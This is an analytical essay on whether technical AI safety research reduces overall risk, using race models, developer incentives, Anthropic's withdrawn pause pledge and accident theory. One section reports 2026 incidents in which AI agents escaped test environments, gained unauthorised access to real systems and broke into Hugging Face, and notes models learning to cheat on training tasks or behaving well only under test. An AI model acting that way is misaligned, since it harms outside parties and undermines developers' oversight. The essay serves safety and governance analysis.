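Suppose both firms offer the most capable agent they can build with a risk of 2% or less. At first, that agent controls half of the grid. If a breakthrough halves the risks, both firms will offer an agent that controls all of it. The new agent will be more useful to the city, but the risk will still be 2%.

The breakthrough still reduces risk in two situations. If it cuts the risks by 90%, the firms will again expand to control the whole grid, but the risk will fall to 0.4% because they can't expand any further. The breakthrough also helps if the firms were reckless enough to control the whole grid from the beginning. They were then already at what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively costly, so halving the risk takes it from 4% to 2%. Oddly, small safety improvements may therefore be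 most useful when companies don't care much about safety. Companies that do care have limited their systems' performance to reduce risk, and a small improvement may persuade them to increase it.

A safety improvement can also increase the total risk in this model, but only if it works at all levels of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. However, the model leaves out the possibility that safety research also moves the performance boundary, for example by making an agent reliable enough to run several cities' grids. Companies would then compensate somewhat, though probably less than companies far from the boundary.

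Risk compensation can occur without competition. A monopolist willing to accept a 2% risk would make the same choice as the two firms. Competition, harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation often make the effect larger. A common rule limiting agents to half of the grid would preserve the entire gain from the smaller breakthrough, because the firms could not trade it for performance.

### Cheaper precautions and safer products

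The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a more hopeful result if extended in a way they did not consider. In their model, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Suppose it reduces speed by g units instead, so that a team with capability c and safety s scores c − gs. Better research can lower g, as the two-day test does.

As before, the leader is ahead by D and the teams' enmity is e. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up now has to choose a safety level just below s − D/g. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − D/g to the runner-up, and holding back is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

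s − D/g > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/(ge).

The leader's safety is therefore D/(ge), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 1 and the original cost of g = 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If research halves the cost to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Once g falls to 0.3, safety reaches 1 and the chance of disaster is zero.

The result does not depend on this particular lead. Halving g, the amount a team can gain by taking risks, has the same effect as doubling the range of possible capabilities in the original formulas. When capabilities range from 0 to 2, enmity is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, halving g lowers the average chance of disaster from 42% to 23% with two teams, and from 67% to 45% with five. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines g, but they suggested directing research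 towards approaches where it is small, which is a job for technical researchers.

This is consistent with the trade-off model because the two models are about different improvements. When precautions slow a developer down less, it gains less by cutting corners. After g has halved, the runner-up has to give up 0.6 units of safety to gain 0.3 units of speed, instead of 0.3. In the trade-off model, research makes a given level of performance safer, so a developer risks less by cutting corners.

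The race model can represent this other kind of improvement too. With g = 1, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.4 again, the leader's safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. Suppose research lowers the chance of disaster by a fifth, whatever precautions a team takes. If the leader keeps its precautions at 0.75, its AI will work with a probability of 80%. The runner-up can overtake by reducing its own precautions to just under 0.45, which gives its AI a probability of about 56% of working. Holding back is worth only 0.6 × 80%, or 48%, to the runner-up, so it overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its precautions to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 40%.

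The same calculation for other improvements, always with a lead of 0.3, gives these chances of disaster:

| What research achieves | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 25% |
| Precautions cost half as much speed | 40% | 0% |
| The danger falls by a fifth at every level of precaution | 56% | 40% |
| The danger falls by half at every level of precaution | 35% | 35% |
| The danger falls by 90% at every level of precaution | 7% | 7% |

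When enmity is 1, the runner-up is already willing to abandon all its precautions, so it can't cut any more and every improvement helps. When enmity is 0.4, both teams start out fairly careful, and only a large improvement in the product makes up for the care they abandon. Making precautions less burdensome helps in both columns. The increases in risk depend on the strong assumptions that research reduces the danger in the same proportion everywhere and that the smallest advantage decides the race.

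Real techniques may not fit neatly into either category. A device that disconnects a faulty agent before a line burns out makes an untested agent less dangerous, so developers are more tempted to skip the tests. But if the device also lets engineers safely test the agent on a live grid, it makes testing cheaper. To predict the device's overall effect, one would need to know whether the added temptation or the cheaper testing matters more.

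### Races between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that compete for a risky technology such as AI weapons. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may learn more over time. In each period, it can wait or deploy the technology. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it has reached the second level, a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would also hurt its rival. At the third level the technology is completely safe, so both states have a reason to wait.

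In one example, the states have low enmity and one is ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts. If the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version, which has a 5% risk. But if the risk of the most powerful version is below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they can from the start.

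The paper's settings imply that when the most powerful version has a 25% risk and the states are too frightened to use it, the race ends in disaster about 4% of the time. If safety research reduces that risk to 15%, the race ends in disaster about 16% of the time. Even if research reduces it to 5%, the overall chance of disaster is about 5%, still slightly higher than the original 4%.

With higher enmity, the states deploy dangerous versions anyway, so improvements start to reduce overall risk sooner. Stafford and colleagues also found that lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. These results hold under several changes to the model, such as including more than two states or assuming the technology never becomes completely safe.

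The paper applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons. Major military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons because they fear terrible mistakes, and partial progress on safety might persuade them that the weapons are good enough. The paper therefore suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially. Researchers could also focus on making a weaker system safe, so that states choose it over a more powerful and riskier one. The advice to wait would be hard to follow because, in the example, the states' behaviour depends on whether a risk is above 20% or below 17%, and nobody can measure the risk of a new weapon that precisely.

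In this model, sharing knowledge with a rival can also lower the overall risk. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with inferior technology, it may gamble on deploying that technology at once. Catching up would let it get the same performance more safely. The race model in the previous section, where a large lead always makes the leader safer, leaves out this possibility.

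### A company's own threshold

Companies can face a similar threshold. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a forum post, points out that a company won't sell a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, and that people won't deploy an AI they expect to kill them. But a developer doesn't fully account for what others would lose in a catastrophe, so it will tolerate more risk than it should. Suppose it would deploy a system with a 5% chance of catastrophe but not one with a 10% chance. If safety research lowers the chance from 10% to 4%, the developer deploys the system, and the world's risk from it rises from zero to 4%. Krueger's "ditch of danger" describes the same pattern.

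Whether this happens depends on how AI systems fail. If failures are continuous, so that a slightly safer system does slightly less harm, research helps once a system is in use. The dangerous case is a system that seems safe until it suddenly isn't, perhaps because it has learned to recognise when it is being tested. Research on ordinary faults might then make weaker systems profitable and encourage companies to build the one that fails. The post still favours continuing safety research while its value is uncertain, on the grounds that a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A commenter doubted this, because people whose salaries depend on a programme can make it very hard to stop.

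The calculation also assumes that nobody would have deployed the system without the research. If a competitor would have released it at a 10% risk, lowering the risk to 4% clearly helps. The threshold argument is therefore weakest in a reckless industry, where premise 1 is most obviously true.

### Computing power and the cost of safety

Developers also decide how much to spend on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer with more performance is more likely to win. Three numbers describe the technology:

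- α is how quickly safety grows with the computing power spent on it.
- β is how quickly performance grows with the computing power spent on it.
- θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance grows.

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 9 to 1, a 10% chance of disaster. If θ is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to about 8.5%. If θ is 2, it rises to about 13.6%, even though safety spending has doubled.

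Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, more expensive computing power increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β. In that case, cheaper computing makes everyone less safe, because performance grows faster than safety. If θ is low or negative, making a system safe adds little or no extra cost (the "safety tax"). They give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are both safe and capable. They also cite a finding that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improve similarly as the models grow, but this is only weak evidence about θ for more dangerous systems.

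Technical research could change these numbers. A method that keeps working as systems become more capable would lower θ, and developers could then become safer as they grew. A safeguard that engineers have to rebuild for every new generation would lower it much less. The steepness of the trade-off therefore depends partly on what researchers discover, although Premise 2 treats it as fixed.

Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidies for computing power. A very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. But a moderate subsidy can increase the danger, sometimes even when it goes to the more safety-conscious developer, because the others may neglect safety to keep up. They checked their claims numerically for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them mathematically.

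### The argument that research holds back careful developers

In the models so far, every developer can use the new technique. A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, describes a danger that arises when only some of them do. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. The argument has four steps:

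- More capable developers improve their systems faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own AI for research.
- Cautious developers progress more slowly than reckless ones. Tests use computing power, a failed test may mean retraining a model, and investors may prefer a company that spends less on safety.
- Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong policy work, cautious developers will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend than reckless ones will.

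If all four are true, each new safeguard slows down the careful developers, and the reckless ones take and keep the lead. The author thinks the world would be better off with weak research and weak policy than with strong research and weak policy, because careful developers would then stay close enough to win sometimes. The best outcome combines strong research with strong policy, so that every developer has to meet the same standard. The post recommends spending more on advocacy and policy, ideally without cutting research budgets, but by redirecting money from them if necessary. It comes closer than the 2019 article to arguing that governance should take priority over technical safety for effort and money.

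The author thinks the second step may be the weakest and lists several ways the argument could fail. Safer developers might attract investors and business customers. Reckless ones might suffer failures that set them back further than testing would have. Research might make tests cheaper, so that caution hardly slows anyone down. The author answers that investors show little sign of demanding safety, that businesses care more about problems such as data leaks than about extinction, and that a misaligned AI might hide its faults until it is too late. The reply about investors is fair, but the reply about cheaper tests is thin, because the author argues only that investors might still avoid careful companies, believing that they waste money.

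The author also raises the possible objection that even the worst developers might adopt some of the research. A made-up example shows that this can determine whether the research raises or lowers the total risk. Suppose a cautious developer and a reckless one each have a 50% chance of leading, and the leader causes a catastrophe with a probability of 5% if it is cautious and 20% if it is reckless. The total risk is 12.5%. New research reduces the cautious developer's risk to 2%, but slows it down so much that its chance of leading falls to 30%. The total risk rises to 14.6%. But if the reckless developer adopts enough of the research to lower its own risk from 20% to 16%, the total falls to 11.8%, which is lower than it was without the research.

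The post has no data on how much safeguards slow developers down or how unevenly developers adopt them. It cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense as evidence that caution is expensive, but by its own account the cost came from turning down a contract. Refusing certain customers is a company policy, and it would cost the same without any alignment research. The argument also applies only to research that produces expensive safeguards, since research that makes existing safeguards cheaper would help the cautious developer keep up.

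### Why developers adopt some techniques and not others

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some independent support to the idea that caution can be a handicap, noting that firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. It also says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. So premise 2 is too strong if it means that competing developers use no safety techniques.

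Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) offers an explanation of which safety techniques developers use. It describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can persuade the developer to give up more, or they can invent techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness. If a company will accept a 5% slowdown, it won't adopt a safeguard that slows it down by 20%. Research that reduces the slowdown to 2% can get the safeguard adopted without any change in the company's incentives.

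The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that a few people inside AI companies will considerably reduce the risk of misalignment by implementing techniques that require little sacrifice from the companies. This is a judgement by someone who works on such techniques. The author has become less enthusiastic about this approach and now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices for safety.

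The budget model works well if the developer shares the researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, or if employees can negotiate directly over which safeguards it uses. It works badly if the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the company then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them most easily, which may not be what reduces the danger most. Laws can also require the wrong safeguard, since lawmakers have to choose in advance, consider what inspectors can verify and deal with lobbying. Governance can therefore increase a company's safety effort and still direct much of it towards appearances.

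For this reason, Redwood Research favours techniques that work even if the company using them isn't very sincere. One example is AI control, which aims to prevent a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. According to the essay, outsiders can check control measures more reliably than they can check alignment. A reader worried that AI systems' growing ability to hack could cancel many of the gains, because the monitoring tools can be attacked too.

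### Which technical work the premise threatens

Premise 2 is most convincing for research that makes a dangerous system slightly safer while its developers are still holding it back out of fear. That fear provides some protection, and a modest safety improvement can remove the fear while the system is still dangerous. The premise is also convincing for expensive safeguards, because the developers who most need them are the least likely to adopt them.

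The argument that developers offset safety gains by taking more risk is much less convincing for research that makes tests faster and precautions cheaper. Uber, for example, kept Volvo's emergency braking on once engineers had solved the radar conflict, although it made the change only after a death. The benefits of very large improvements are also fairly secure, as are those of repairs to systems that developers already run at full power, because developers have little room to offset them.

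Methods for detecting danger could improve safety or worsen it. If a new test shows that a popular model is unsafe, a careful company may withdraw the model while a careless one keeps selling its own, which is the concern raised in the 2026 post. But a regulator needs the same test to make both companies stop. The value of such research depends heavily on whether anyone has the authority to act on the result, which is a good reason to fund governance but not to stop developing tests.

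## Whether one developer's caution lowers the risk

Elaine Herzberg would probably have lived if Uber alone had been more careful. According to premise 3, such cases are unusual, and a change in one developer's behaviour leaves the risk about the same. A developer can change the risk from its own systems and still leave the total risk from all developers about the same, because the total also depends on how the others respond.

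Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident this year, and these chances are independent. The chance of at least one accident is 27%. If one developer eliminates its own risk and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 19%. To bring it back to 27%, each of the other two would need a risk of almost 15%. So for premise 3 to hold, a careful developer's rivals must become more dangerous because of its caution, not just stay as careless as they were. They might do so by winning its customers, as in the power-grid example, or by hurrying to exploit its delay. They might instead copy its precautions or feel less need to hurry, and then the total would fall below 19%.

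In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where only the winner's precautions count, the leader's caution can raise or lower the risk. Suppose the leader, again ahead by 0.3, insists on total safety. The runner-up can now win with a safety level just below 0.7, so the chance of disaster is about 30%. With an enmity of 1, this is much lower than the 70% in the ordinary race, even though the careful team loses. With an enmity of 0.4, the risk in the ordinary race was only 25%, so the leader's caution makes a disaster slightly more likely.

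### A model of three competing developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a working paper dated November, the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan tries to quantify the difference between one developer's restraint and a rule common to all developers. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between customers and research on more capable AI. The more it devotes to capability research, the sooner it reaches the end of the period.

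Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a developer a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level. But a catastrophe caused by any of the three destroys the value of all three. Slower development is safer because researchers learn more about safety before the most dangerous systems arrive.

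Gan works out how much danger a month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. The danger accumulates over the period to a total hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A racing developer accepts another month only if it lowers H by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. κ is how strongly a lead affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's figures, this comes to 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. If the three developers decided together, they would accept any month that lowered H by at least r, or 0.0025, because they would count the danger to all of them, and one of them would win the prize anyway.

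Racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

Gan then lets only one developer slow down, while its two rivals choose whatever suits them best:

| Share of computing power for capability research | Rivals' share if one developer adopts it | Risk if one developer adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it |
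|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (the common rule) | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One developer's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the same restraint achieves when it binds everyone. Gan stresses how small this is, but one developer out of three could hardly be expected to achieve much more than a third, and a fall in risk from 75% to 57% is not "about the same". The rivals slow down in response, which lowers the risk further, because extra speed improves their chances less when one competitor is effectively out of the race. If they had kept half of their computing power in research, the risk would have been about 61%, by a rough calculation from Gan's figures. The rivals could speed up instead if the prize were small compared with what a developer is worth without it.

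The model gives much less reason to hope that any developer would choose restraint. Gan's formulas imply that a developer that adopted the common rule alone would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. Gan concludes that developers would break a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. This is a reason to expect that few developers would slow down alone, which is a different claim from premise 3.

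Gan also considers a case in which every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety but remains free to race. The risk falls from 75.0% to 53.6%, although the developers offset part of the gain by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the risk to 4.1%. Most of the total reduction comes from the rule, which lowers the risk to 5.8% even with the original safety spending.

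All these figures describe an assumed scenario. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, and chose κ to produce that result, so the model is no evidence that real developers race this hard. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The paper cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of only 5% to 10%, and if the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

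The common rule is also extreme. It would reduce capability research to less than a thousandth of all computing power for almost six years. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47%, not far below the 57% that one very restrained developer achieves alone.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reached a conclusion close to premise 3 in February 2026. In the first version of its safety policy, it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

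Anthropic's reason was a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This goes further than premise 3, because it means one developer's caution could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

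The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, for example, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development and to have an outside expert review its risk reports. It recommends that every developer also make a strong case that even malicious employees could not use such a system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, but it made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that its competitors are following them too. According to *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), an article in Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

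Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

This is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, which supports premise 1. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because Anthropic had not tried a long pause and seen its rivals take its place. The company also benefits from being free to continue development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and he asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

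OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in April 2025. It said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*, a Greek report of a TechCrunch story. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

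Such conditions make premise 3 harder to defend. If several developers will be careful only as long as the others are, one reckless release can lead the others to loosen their safeguards, and one developer's continued caution can help keep those safeguards in place. A change in a single developer's behaviour could then greatly affect the total risk.

### The incidents of 2026 and their stated causes

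In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during three cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth case. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another incident with a Claude model, from its own tests.

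OpenAI described the causes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Anthropic did so in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and a later, more detailed assessment. The table lists the main causes they named, with an estimate of whether the developer could have removed each one without any change by its competitors.

| Stated cause | Named by | Could the developer alone have removed it? |
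|---|---|---|
| It did not extend the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests | OpenAI | Yes |
| Its monitoring did not cover the tests in question | OpenAI | Yes |
| Staff noticed early signs, but the company responded too slowly | OpenAI | Yes |
| A testing partner's environment was wrongly connected to the internet | Anthropic | Yes, with the partner |
| Other companies' software had unknown flaws | OpenAI | Partly, by relying on it less |
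| Some training tasks rewarded cheating | OpenAI; Anthropic, as a partial explanation | Partly |
| Models misread evidence that a system was real, or took harmful actions to finish a task | Anthropic | Partly; Anthropic found no single root cause |

Several of these causes were within an individual company's control. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The other incident was different because the AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

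These incidents count against premise 3, because internal tests don't serve customers who could switch to a rival. If OpenAI had postponed its tests until the monitoring was ready, no competitor would have run them in its place and broken into Hugging Face. Premise 3 is therefore less plausible for accidents during training and testing than for accidents with released products.

Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's post of 31 August gives competition as a cause. But Anthropic wrote that by spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and a company in less of a hurry might have produced fewer. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither company has much reason to say that it cut corners to beat the other. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access for an independent investigation. METR and Redwood Research have reviewed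 OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

One developer's conduct also affected the others. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, where it found its first three incidents. While strengthening its defences in the autumn, OpenAI discovered that a known bug in a widely used data-compression tool was a security risk. The tool's developers had corrected the source code in February but released updated versions only after OpenAI told them, so OpenAI's work also makes anyone who installs the update safer.

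OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become as capable soon. If their developers make similar mistakes, the total risk could rise even if OpenAI and Anthropic make none.

### The training pauses

Within six months of Anthropic's policy change, both companies had paused some of their training without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Much of the paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by earning rewards for success at tasks.

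| When | Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | About a month |
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer, after the incidents | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |

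In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that pausing was very expensive and delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended. Anthropic told Axios that its summer pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

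This is evidence against a strong version of premise 1, in which competition never lets a developer slow down. But it doesn't show how much caution a developer would choose if nobody were watching. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune on Anthropic's summer pause, linked both companies' decisions to concerns about rogue agents. By then the public knew about the incidents, and a government institute had reported one of them. OpenAI had another reason to pause, early evidence that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. It began the September pause after another research model had gained limited internet access. By then a US senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company in that position may pause to protect its reputation or its own computers as much as to protect outsiders.

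Anthropic's measures in the spring are better evidence of voluntary caution, because they came before the public incidents. In February it undid three days of training after seeing signs that a model was learning to cheat. During the April freeze, it withdrew more than 10% of its training tasks until it had fixed them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Even these measures had commercial benefits, since customers don't want a model that cheats and Anthropic doesn't want anyone to steal its models.

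The pauses were also short. In Gan's model, a two-week delay against two otherwise equal rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize only from 33.3% to about 32.5%. Companies may accept that loss but still refuse to fall a year behind. We also don't know how the pauses affected the total risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training that summer, so neither case shows how a rival behaves when only one developer pauses.

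### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord asks each company for four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The controls are meant to prevent models from unintentionally hacking into other systems, as models had done that summer.

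The accord covers several competitors at once but is not a common rule. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally enforceable, and all six signatories are American companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord leaves each company to work with its own auditor and does not specify a single method of testing.

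Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each developer free to choose its speed. Its audits might still lead developers to take more care, and in the model more safety work by everyone lowers the risk considerably, but Gan does not calculate how well the audits would work. Making the four layers compulsory would not change the incentive to hurry either. In the model, that incentive disappears only with a binding common rule on speed or with complete, immediate publication of every developer's findings, so that nobody can get ahead.

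Anthropic supports coordination of this kind. In its post of 31 August, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordination across the industry, which it distinguished from a company's own decisions to put safety before speed. Lawfulness matters because competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards could raise such concerns.

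By late October, there was little sign that the accord had changed how quickly companies worked. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, two days after the signing. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company first tested and repaired its own defences. The accord did not require OpenAI to get anyone else's approval.

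## Accidents that better incentives would not prevent

According to premise 4, few serious accidents would remain if developers had the right incentives. The Uber crash fits this premise, because the company already had a braking system that would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg. But a developer can use a remedy only if somebody has found one, and nobody will look for a remedy for a danger they haven't noticed.

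Accidents can therefore result from negligence or from ignorance. Negligence here means that somebody knew a remedy and the developer didn't use it, whether through haste, carelessness or an honest slip. Ignorance means that nobody knew a remedy, or that nobody had seen the danger. Both can happen to developers with good incentives as well as bad ones:

| | Incentives are inadequate | Incentives are adequate |
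|---|---|---|
| **Somebody knows a remedy** | A hurried firm skips the tests that would have revealed the fault in its power-grid agent | Anthropic and a testing partner intend to keep a test environment off the internet, but a mistake leaves it connected |
| **Nobody knows a remedy** | A firm rushes out an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test | An airliner's fuselage tears open in flight after the design has passed its maker's tests |

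The Anthropic example is debatable, since a company in less of a hurry might have checked the connection again. Better incentives deal most directly with the firm that skips its tests. They could also stop the other hurried firm from selling its unreliable agent, if it knows the agent is unreliable. They would help much less with the airliner if its maker didn't know anything needed fixing. A sole developer with no deadline can have that kind of accident too.

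### Small faults that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some accidents are unavoidable however well people manage the technology. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains his theory using the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a blocked water filter tripped the valves controlling the flow of cold water into the cooling system. Backup valves should have taken over but were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then failed, while a faulty light indicated that it had worked. Each fault was unremarkable by itself, but together they left the operators struggling to understand what was happening in the reactor.

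Perrow called such events "normal accidents", meaning that they are inevitable in certain systems, not that they are common. He expected them in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways people don't expect or can't see, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads too quickly for anyone to intervene. A nuclear reactor meets both conditions. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because the collapse of one department seldom brings down another, and an assembly line is tightly coupled but simple.

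Engineers know how to make a better valve, but they can't make every part of a reactor nearly perfect or foresee every combination of small faults. Some normal accidents would therefore happen even with better incentives. This counts against premise 4, but it doesn't necessarily favour technical safety, because Perrow thought the only complete defence was not to build certain systems at all, which is a decision for governance. *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents*, which applies Perrow's theory to the Japanese nuclear disaster, also argues that some complex systems are too dangerous. It adds that governments and businesses can always do more to prevent serious accidents through regulation, design and training.

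Perrow did not think most accidents were normal in his sense. He excluded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas leak at Bhopal and the explosion at Chernobyl. When a single part failed and the damage spread predictably, he blamed the institutions responsible, because sufficiently rigorous tests and inspections should have prevented the accident. Premise 4 could therefore still hold for most accidents if his theory is correct. Downer's objection is more damaging because he denies that rigorous engineers could prevent all these other accidents.

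### A fuselage that passed its tests

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was swept out through the hole and killed. The pilots managed to land the plane.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a tear. Straps divided its metal skin into panels ten inches square, so that a growing crack would change direction at a strap and one panel would flap open, releasing the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many times as it expected in a plane's working life, and found no major cracks. Later it bought and tested an old 737. The results of all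 these tests matched its calculations.

Unlike the test fuselages, the plane in Hawaii was 19 years old, flew in warm, salty air, and had badly bonded glue between its metal sheets. Salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks grew around a row of rivets and then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches. Engineers knew that such cracks occurred, but believed that none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections.

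Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that happens because a technical assumption proves wrong, although people had good reasons to hold it. Tests can't remove this danger entirely, because engineers rely on the same theories they are testing to decide which features of the real world to reproduce. Boeing's engineers, for example, thought that the number of flights determined how quickly a fuselage wore out, so they simulated many flights in a dry laboratory.

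Flight 243 is only partly a case of ignorance. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had defects that caused cracks. The airline protested that the plane met all the regulator's requirements. Downer argues that the warning signs were clear only in hindsight, because inspectors who saw the cracks would not have known what they meant. If he is wrong, better maintenance could have prevented the accident. His argument also shows that premise 4 has exceptions, but he doesn't estimate how common such epistemic accidents are.

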